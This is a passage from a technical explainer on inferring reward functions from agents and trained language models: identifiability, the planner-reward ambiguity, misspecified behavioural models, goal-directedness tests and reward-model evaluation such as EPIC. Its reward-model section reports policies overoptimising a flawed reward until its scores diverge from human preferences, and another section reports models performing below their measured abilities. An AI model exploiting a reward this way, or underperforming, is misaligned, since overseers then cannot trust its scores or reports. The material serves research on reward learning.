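Ambiguity in the reward is harmless if all the rewards that fit the behaviour equally well give the same result in the intended use. A noisily rational policy is enough to find the best policy in the same environment, because shaping and S′-redistribution don't affect which policy is best. It isn't enough to find out whether the agent gets anything from being in B. An optimal policy is also enough to find the best policy, but not to rank the others. Training algorithms often don't reach the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ordering of policies may be prudent.

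By this rule, processing can't restore information that the evidence has lost. For example, one can compute a policy from the exact long-run value of every action, so if those values are too ambiguous for some purpose, the policy is too. Combining two sources can help if each rules out changes that the other allows, but Skalse and colleagues find that most sources within a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways. They see more promise in evidence from several environments.

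### Swapping the actions

The rule so far covers rewards used in the same environment that the evidence came from. To see what happens when the environment changes, take the shaped reward from the two-state example and write it as a function of state and action only, with values of 0 for "go", −0.9 for "stay" and 0 in B. In the original environment, an agent that maximises this function goes to B, as it should.

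If the two actions in A swap effects, "go" leaves the agent in A and "stay" takes it to B. The true reward and the value of reaching B are unchanged, but the recovered function still assigns −0.9 to the action labelled "stay" and 0 to the one labelled "go". A planner that maximises the recovered function will therefore choose "go" at every step and never leave A. Its return under that function is 0, the highest possible. Its true return is also 0, although it could have been 9.

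The mistake comes from writing the reward in terms of actions. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state s′, which the action always determined in the original environment. After the swap, actions lead to different next states, so the recorded rewards no longer differ from the true reward by a shaping term.

Making the reward depend on the next state would avoid this, if the right values were known. A reward of 0 for moving from A to B and −0.9 for remaining in A, whatever the action is called, gives the right policy after the swap. But before the swap, "go" could not leave the agent in A and "stay" could not take it to B, so the original behaviour contains no examples of these transitions. Because they were impossible, S′-redistribution allows any reward for them, and a learning algorithm has to assume values.

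Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any true reward and any two transition rules, one can choose any average rewards under the second rule for the states and actions where the rules differ, and some reward equivalent to the true one under the first rule will produce them. On the slippery floor, the original reward is 1 for moving forward and 0 for slipping. When the robot slips one time in ten, this averages 0.9, and so do rewards of 0 and 9 or of 2 and −9. If the robot starts slipping half the time, the original reward averages 0.5, but the first alternative averages 4.5 and the second −3.5. A planner choosing between this floor and a safe route worth 1 would wrongly cross the floor if it used the first alternative.

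This result requires a reward that may depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution is no longer possible. Skalse and Abate argue that analyses restricted to such rewards miss important structure. The restriction also assumes something about the target that may be false, and as the swapped actions show, it isn't enough to make a reward transfer.

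### Any value function will do

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe all the rewards that fit the behaviour of a maximum causal entropy agent, a common kind that they call *entropy-regularised*. Its entropy bonus has weight λ, and its reward r(s, a) depends on state and action.

Let V(s) be the value of a state to this agent, including the entropy bonus. Taking action a is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The agent picks a with probability

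π(a|s) = exp( [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s) ] / λ ),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′ and the sum runs over all next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′).

An observer who knows the policy, the transitions, γ and λ knows everything on the right-hand side except V. The theorem is that V can take any values. Each choice of values gives exactly one reward function, and for that reward the observed policy is optimal and the chosen values are correct.

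Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk entries. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state.

For the two-state example with λ = 1, the entropy-regularised agent in A goes about 61% of the time and stays about 39%. Here are three of the infinitely many rewards that produce exactly this policy, with a prediction from each of what a less patient agent would do:

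| Chosen values of A and B | "go" pays | "stay" pays | B pays per step | How often the agent would go if γ were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.49 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 55% |
| 0 and 0 | −0.49 | −0.95 | 0 | 61% |
| 0 and −10 | 8.51 | −0.95 | −1 | 99% |

The first row is the true reward. In the second, the agent just prefers the action "go", and the reward is the logarithm of the policy itself. (The log-ratio reward for language models also comes from setting the values to zero, but with the base model's probabilities divided out.) In the third, B is always unpleasant, and the agent goes there only for a large one-off reward. Even if we know the policy perfectly, we can't tell from it whether the agent likes the place it is heading for.

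A good fit in one environment is no evidence that the agent has a reward, because every policy that gives each action nonzero probability is optimal for an entropy-regularised agent with some reward. This includes a policy generated at random.

The result has a precursor in economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to both Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite tables of states to continuous states and actions, where the reward is again known only up to potential shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

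Econometricians often resolve the ambiguity with a *normalisation*, such as fixing the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. In the example, if the reference is "stay" in A and the only available action in B, "go" gets a reward of 9 and everything else gets 0. This is a convenient way to pick one function from the set, and that function reproduces the policy. But the normalisation is false because B really pays 1, and after the actions are swapped, a planner using this function would try to collect a nonexistent reward of 9 per step in A.

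### A second agent or a second environment

The last column of the table suggests how to tell the three rewards apart. They produce the same behaviour in an agent with γ = 0.9 but different behaviour in one with γ = 0.5, because the less patient agent puts less weight on what happens in B. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

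We can write the formula for r(s, a) once for each agent, using that agent's policy and unknown values. Setting the two versions equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which no policy can reveal because it doesn't affect behaviour.

With at least two actions in every state, these unknowns cannot always satisfy all the equations. If no solution exists, the two agents don't share a reward, or at least one of them isn't entropy-regularised in the assumed way. A second environment therefore makes it possible to find out that the whole description is wrong, which the first alone could not.

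The word "sufficiently" matters in practice. Suppose the second agent in the example has γ = 0.89 instead of 0.5. The reward is still determined in principle, but this agent goes 61.1% of the time under the true reward and 61.3% under the taste for "go", so telling the two apart would take hundreds of thousands of observed choices. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations need to be *well conditioned*, meaning that a small error in the estimated policies does not cause a large error in the reward. Reading probabilities directly from a trained model removes the sampling error, but a slightly wrong assumption about how the agent chooses can still cause a large error in the reward.

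*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for the condition. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ are the transition tables for that action in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. The paper also extends the test to any number of experts.

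The test shows that two discount factors in one environment are enough only if the actions differ enough in where they lead. If, in each state, every action has the same effect, watching even a hundred agents with different discount factors won't reveal what any state is worth to them.

In simulations the condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all of them. They also used a 100-cell grid with noisy moves. There, the behaviour of experts who faced two different amounts of noise determined the reward up to a constant, and so did the behaviour of experts who faced the same noise but had different discount factors.

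### What no number of experts can show

Many environments contain something that affects the agent but that the agent can't affect, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues call this an *exogenous variable* and prove that, if there is one, no number of experts can determine the reward, even up to a constant. For example, giving an agent a bonus of 5 on every sunny day doesn't change its behaviour, because it can't affect the weather.

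This loss matters to someone who wants to know what the agent values, but not to a planner. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask for less than the full reward. They ask whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to the best policy in some new environment, and prove that it does exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. This is again a condition on the ranks of matrices, so one can check it without observing the third expert.

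They tested this on a grid with wind, where each state records the agent's position and the wind direction. The wind pushes the agent one step further each time, and each expert acted under a different wind distribution. The recovered reward never matched the true one, but experts beyond the fourth added no information. The reward recovered from those four produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

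A second test used a model from finance, in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, so determining the reward would have required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. The transfer condition still held for a third environment in which the productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for the two observed firms.

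*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly sets a weaker goal for games between several agents, which is to find a reward that leads a player to respond to the others approximately as the true reward would. Even this can be impossible when the evidence comes from one fixed pair of policies.

### Getting further by assuming more

The other way to shrink the set of possible rewards is to assume something about the reward's form. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The behaviour of two experts was then enough to determine the weights exactly, with no free constant. Without the assumption, the same two experts' behaviour had been far from enough to determine the reward.

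A simpler assumption, which Ng and Russell made, is that the reward depends only on the state. One agent can then be enough. In the two-state example, the true reward is the only one in the table that is the same for "go" and "stay". The odds of going rather than staying imply that B is worth 0.51 more than A. If we put that difference into the formula and require both actions in A to have the same reward, the reward per step is exactly 1 higher in B than in A. A planner with this reward would still act correctly after the swap, because the reward depends on places and not on the names of actions.

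Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for this to work, which Fu and colleagues had stated less precisely in 2018. An environment does not meet this condition if it alternates between two kinds of state, so that every action taken by day leads to a night state and every action taken by night leads to a day state. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward in every day state and subtracting 10 in every night state leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because the discounted loss of each night exactly cancels the gain of the day before it.

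Most policies have no state-only reward that fits them, because fitting one generally means satisfying more equations than there are values to choose. If one does fit in a large environment with many actions, that is some support for the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example one always fits, so the fit doesn't support the assumption.

### A trained policy is not automatically a second expert

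The theorems about using evidence from several environments assume that the agent is *optimal* for the same reward in each one. We can easily put a trained model in different environments, but if its weights are fixed, it may keep acting as it did before, even where that is no longer optimal.

The swapped actions show what can go wrong. Suppose the entropy-regularised agent learned in the original environment to choose "go" 61% of the time, and still does so after the swap, although "go" now keeps it in A. An analyst who treats the two sets of observations as coming from two experts can solve the equations and finds exactly one solution up to a constant, shown in the second row of the table: −0.49 for "go", −0.95 for "stay" and 0 in B. The analyst concludes that the agent likes the action "go" itself and has no interest in B.

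That answer correctly describes what this fixed policy does in both environments, but it is wrong about the training reward, and its uniqueness makes it look more secure than it is. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert could replace several if the environment varies over time and the expert adapts to the changes. With a trained model, we first have to check whether it adapts, for instance by swapping the actions and seeing whether the agent still reaches B.

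## Assumptions about how the agent chooses

The analyst who mistook a fixed policy for a second expert got a precise but wrong answer because the agent did not choose as the analyst assumed. Every method of recovering a reward needs an assumption about how the agent chooses, called a *behavioural model*. The usual ones are that the agent is optimal, that it is Boltzmann-rational, or that it maximises causal entropy along with its reward. Skalse and Abate point out that these are all far too simple for people, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

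### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer when both the reward function and the behavioural model are unknown. They represent the behavioural model as a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so more observations can't help.

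Suppose someone who is offered tea or coffee always takes tea. Here are three compatible pairs:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful host would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | anything | anything | no way to tell |

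Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π. Their one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Observing an agent in several environments can remove the ambiguity that potential shaping causes, but not the ambiguity between a rational planner with reward R and an anti-rational planner with reward −R. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so the two planners would still behave identically if we replaced the coffee with water or put the tea at the end of a long walk.

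If rewards lie between −1 and 1, serving the wrong drink can lower the guest's reward by 2. A host who assumes nothing about the planner can't guarantee an expected loss below 1, and tossing a coin already guarantees a loss no greater than that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that every policy has, for some reward, a regret of at least half the largest possible. Watching the guest drink tea therefore hasn't improved the host's guarantee. Copying the guest is still safe, as was copying the agent that always picked a.

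### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended split

Calling the tea drinker anti-rational seems contrived, and one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it, by running the planner on the reward. A compatible pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But some uninformative pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

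- the indifferent planner, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, with the negative of that reward

Each of the three pairs of planner and reward takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so all are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of someone's preferences and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

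These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could devise a language in which the intended pair has the shortest description, but it would be a strange one.

They also argue, without proving it, that the intended pair is more complex than the uninformative ones. For example, in one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the policy already covers that behaviour. The intended pair must also specify how much of each price was a mistake, which the policy alone doesn't settle. People's judgements on such questions vary between cultures, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. If the claim is false, simplicity might exclude the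 indifferent planner, but it would still not distinguish a reward from its negative.

People nonetheless routinely attribute preferences to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions not learned from observation. Even weak ones narrow the possibilities considerably in the tea example. Assuming that people don't systematically choose what they like least excludes the anti-rational planner, and assuming that their choices depend on what they like excludes the indifferent one.

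Assumptions about the structure of the planner can also separate mistakes from preferences. If a chess player walks into a checkmate six moves away, limited foresight explains it better than a wish to lose. Limited foresight is a less plausible explanation if the player repeatedly declines to checkmate in one move. One could also try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and others tried this in 2019, learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and had significant practical difficulties.

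### When the behavioural model is wrong

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, two machine learning researchers, have shown how procrastination can cause IRL to infer the wrong reward. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1 that day, and finishing gives her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never, but real people often put off tasks they care about until the last minute.

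Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on a record of Alice waiting until the ninth day to do the work. One version assumed she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work, the estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because noise now seemed to explain the whole record. Another version allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which immediate costs get especially large weight. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

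Checking a model's predictions may not reveal this kind of error. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks is right on 99 days out of 100, and a theory that is right about the goal but slightly wrong about how they plan could score worse. If a shortcut to the goal then opened up, the better-scoring theory would wrongly predict that they would keep doing the boring task.

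A reward function may correctly predict what someone would do in every hypothetical situation and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. "Bob values smoking" predicts his behaviour well, but they would not expect a helpful assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. The view, which some people would hold, that Bob does prefer to smoke and is mistaken about himself is also a normative assumption, and his behaviour doesn't support it over the view that he doesn't prefer to smoke.

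Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the point by imagining unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open even with these advantages. The table already predicts the person perfectly, but prediction alone allows at best imitation. Doing *better* than the person requires deciding which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and he doubts that describing human mistakes is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. Simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect them to be good enough for designing a city.

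Christiano argues that the problem is hard, but his argument leaves room for other approaches. Several authors have suggested predicting what people would choose if they had more information and more time to think. This replaces the description of human mistakes with an assumption that reflection brings choices closer to values. For reward extraction, Christiano's argument is strongest when someone hopes to use the recovered reward to improve on the model it came from.

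### How wrong a behavioural model can be

No behavioural model of people is exactly right, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study an algorithm that assumes one rule for turning rewards into policies while the agent follows another. They count the recovered reward as close enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. They find that the optimality assumption is highly sensitive to error, Boltzmann rationality tolerates at least moderate error, and maximum causal entropy is somewhere in between.

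If an agent picks a 70% of the time, b 20% and c 10%, the reward function we recover depends on how we assume it chooses. If we assume it is optimal, every option it takes must be among the best, so we infer that all three have the same reward and lose the ranking. If we assume it is Boltzmann-rational but take the noise level to be 1 when it is really 2, we recover the right ranking, but the differences in reward are half their true size.

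None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition rule. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor somewhat surprising, and it is a problem because researchers often choose that factor fairly arbitrarily. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent can have nothing, an apple now, or a cake one step later, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2. Its discount factor is 0.5, so the cake is worth 0.6 when it chooses, and it usually takes the apple. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer a reward of about 0.63 for the cake. If the apple and the cake are then both available immediately, a planner using the recovered reward will pick the apple, although the agent gets more reward from the cake.

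These results apply to unlimited data, and they cover only whether a recovered reward is right or wrong, not how wrong it is. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and others in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the reward, and a more accurate model reduced those errors. So improving the model can be worthwhile even if it will never be perfect.

### What we know about a trained model's planner

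The developers of a trained model know much of its planner, including the training algorithm, the base model and the weight β of the KL penalty. They can exclude the anti-rational planner because training pushed the score up, and the indifferent planner because a different reward would have led to different updates. They can also train a model on a reward they wrote themselves and check whether their method recovers it, which nobody can do with a person. Outsiders who can only query the model can't determine the scale of the reward because they don't know β, or tell what training added because they don't have the base model.

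The planner in this case is the training run, which links the training reward to the policy. The behavioural reward may still differ from the training reward, as it did in CoinRun.

Training also usually stops before the policy is optimal, but the standard formula for extracting a reward from a language model assumes that training reached the exact optimum of average score minus penalty. Suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability, β is 1, and the training reward for one of them is higher by 2. At the optimum, the trained model would give the better response 88% of the time. If training stopped at 73%, the formula would return a difference of 1 instead of 2.

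Because training changes the model's behaviour more on some prompts than on others, the recovered reward can be wrong in more than scale. On a prompt unlike any in the training data, the two responses might still be equally likely, and the formula would then return a difference of 0. The recovered reward would favour one response on familiar prompts and be neutral on unfamiliar ones, even if the training reward treated both kinds of prompt the same.

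A model may also make less effort than it is capable of. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual return − return from random actions) ÷ (best return given its abilities − return from random actions).

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements that they could repeat. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height on its own, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. Most models did worse than the simulation, often because they took too few measurements. The models tested were available in March and April 2025, and the scores may not apply to newer ones. But the experiment shows how reward extraction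 can go wrong. A method that assumes noisy optimality would tend to interpret the missing measurements as a dislike of measuring.

### Testing whether there is a goal

Some reward fits almost any policy, so several researchers have proposed formal tests of whether a policy pursues a goal at all.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the same kind of comparison as Langosco and colleagues did in their small grid. A *device* follows a rule, such as "turn right at a wall", and an *agent* pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The method gives each description a prior probability of one half, then updates on how well each explains the observed path. It averages over many possible rules for devices and many possible goals and error rates for agents.

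Orseau and colleagues tried it in a grid with four coloured balloons, where each possible goal was to reach a particular balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation of the path.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
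| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (goal must stay fixed) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| The same path (goal may change) | 64.49 | 30.30 |

For the path that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. For the random path, the device description has a probability of 92%, although neither description explains the path well. The last two rows show how much the result depends on which agents one considers. Allowing agents to change their minds makes the same path look like an agent's instead of a device's. Similarly, a system that pursued something other than the four balloons might look like a device.

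A purely reactive system can still count as an agent on this approach. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe.

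In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the choice between two categories with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function, which here plays the role of a reward function, than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming perfect rationality, they consider agents at every level of competence, each choosing as randomly as its level allows, and use the level that best predicts the system's decisions.

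In their worked example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing gives each move a probability of 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. The best-fitting cheese-seeking mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

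A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The range of competence includes agents that do worse than chance, so it again allows the anti-rational planner. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. This would distinguish the two mice, but only by assuming that the mouse isn't trying to fail.

When the utility function is unknown, the method searches for the one that best predicts the agent's actions, which may describe a narrower goal than the real one. In a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for its actual reward fell, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest goal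 squares, so it seemed to want only those.

The score also depends on what the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect little insight from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. A reward extracted from a language model usually scores that text, so a good fit is poor evidence of a goal. It would be more informative to check whether the model's behaviour can be predicted from some effect of the text, such as whether its code passes a test.

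Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because it only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. A mouse seeking cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and they see no general way to separate goals that differ only in detail. They also object that these models treat the agent as acting alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

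Their point about detail applies to "move right" and "go to the wall" in CoinRun, but a well-chosen experiment separated the two, so the difficulty can sometimes be overcome. MacDermott and colleagues already define goal-directedness as usefulness for prediction, relative to chosen variables, and could accept most of the criticism. Someone judging a recovered reward should therefore ask which alternatives the test considered.

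Experiments show that the planner problem also arises with language model agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

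A small reward for the key would explain these detours, and so would a planner that pursues only the goal square but is easily distracted. Arghal and colleagues think agents of this kind are unlikely to meet the assumptions under which behaviour could identify a goal, such as optimal choice and perfect generalisation to new environments. Making the detour longer would provide some evidence, assuming that the extra distance would weaken a preference for keys but not a distraction.

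## Choosing a test for a recovered reward

Testing a longer detour to the key would answer only one question about one model. Someone with a complete recovered reward function needs a broader test. The available tests have different requirements, such as a training run, a set of human judgements or a second reward function for comparison, and passing any one of them shows that a reward is suitable for only some uses.

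### Training a new policy on the reward

The usual test is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and observe its behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method (a *rollout* is a recorded run of a policy). If the tester knows the target reward, they can use the new policy's return under that reward to calculate its regret. Otherwise, somebody has to judge the behaviour.

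If the new policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to maximise a good reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that it is unclear how much the test's result depends on the algorithm, network architecture and computing power used. It also points out that when people judge the new policy, the test relies on human approval, just as the training did. People will therefore tend to miss the same flaws in the test that they missed during training.

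Reward extraction allows a partial check on failed training, because the original model is still available. The tester can run both policies and add up their returns under the recovered reward. If the new policy earns less than the original, training failed, since a better policy for that reward already existed. If the new policy earns more but behaves worse, the reward is at fault. (If training included a KL penalty, both totals should include it too.)

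A good result can also mislead. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach states A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks A first, then C, then B. A policy trained on it goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three. Passing the rollout test therefore shows only that a reward works for training policies in the tested environment, with something like the tested algorithm. Testing in more environments supports a broader conclusion, but each one usually requires another training run.

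### Agreement with held-out preferences

Another test takes less work. It measures the reward's *accuracy* on comparisons not used to fit it. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward gives the higher score to the response the judge preferred. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes accuracy as the main way researchers evaluate reward models.

A reward model can have high accuracy and still lead to terrible behaviour after training, because accuracy counts all errors equally, while optimisation favours the responses that the reward overrates. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, and a reward model ranks 99 of them correctly but puts the worst one at the top. It gets 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. A policy that picks the higher-scoring of two random responses gives the worst response only 2% of the time. If it picks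 the highest-scoring of 50, it gives the worst one half the time, and if it picks from all 100, it gives the worst one every time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised a series of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked people to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

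Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn played the true reward and the other nine played imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they optimised a language model with 8 billion parameters against the copy, and calculated

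(gain in true reward from optimising the copy) ÷ (gain in true reward from optimising the true reward).

They optimised with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model itself. They ran PPO without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helps predict the result, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results. On maths prompts alone, the correlation under PPO was only 0.15.

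*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that a reward's accuracy on other models' outputs may mislead, because RLHF applies the reward only to the current policy's outputs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, testing on the model's own responses raised the correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most useful test pairs set a very good response against a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards very good responses, so the reward has to be accurate on them. Collecting more responses per prompt also helped a little.

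*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model may have high average accuracy on held-out data and still fail systematically on some group of prompts or for a minority of raters.

What a test measures also depends on whose preferences it uses. Agreement with human judgements is evidence about the intended reward, while agreement with the original model's choices is evidence about the behavioural reward. Either way, a good score shows that the recovered reward is good enough for ranking responses like those in the test, and perhaps for light optimisation such as choosing the best of a few.

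### EPIC: comparing two reward functions directly

Gleave and colleagues developed *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) to test a recovered reward without a training run. If a reference reward is available, EPIC measures the distance between the two. Potential shaping and positive scaling can make equivalent rewards look very different when one is simply subtracted from the other, so EPIC removes these differences first.

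The first step puts each reward into a standard, or *canonical*, form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

The capital letters stand for random states and actions, which one draws independently of each other. If m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random destination, and m̄ is the average of m over all states, the formula becomes

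C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

A potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and changes the averages by amounts that exactly cancel this.

The second step draws transitions from a *coverage distribution*, calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on those transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

This is the *Pearson distance*. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Scaling a reward up doesn't change the distance.

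In the two-state example, B gives a reward of 1 per step and A gives 0, with γ = 0.9. The shaped version uses potentials of 9 for A and 10 for B. Under the true reward, m(A) = 0, m(B) = 1 and m̄ = 0.5, so the canonical reward for going from A to B is 0 + 0.9 − 0 − 0.45 = 0.45. Under the shaped reward, all three averages are −0.45, and the canonical reward for the same transition is again 0.45.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
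|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 1 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The second and third columns have a correlation of zero, so comparing the raw rewards would make them look unrelated. Their EPIC distance is correctly 0.

The version that misled a planner when the actions swapped effects gives a reward of −0.9 for the action labelled "stay" and 0 for everything else. In the original environment it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward, so it would pass a rollout test there. If both action names are available in B with the same effect, and all eight combinations of state, action and next state have equal weight, the correlation between the canonical forms is 0.54 and the EPIC distance is 0.48.

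EPIC can detect the problem because it includes transitions that are impossible in the original environment, such as choosing "go" and remaining in A. Gleave and colleagues included them because a new environment may make them possible. In a small grid, they found a distance of 0.27 between two rewards that have the same optimal policy when moves always succeed, but different optimal policies when the agent can slip towards a cliff.

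They also prove a regret bound. If R is the reference reward, the regret under R from using the recovered reward's optimal policy is at most

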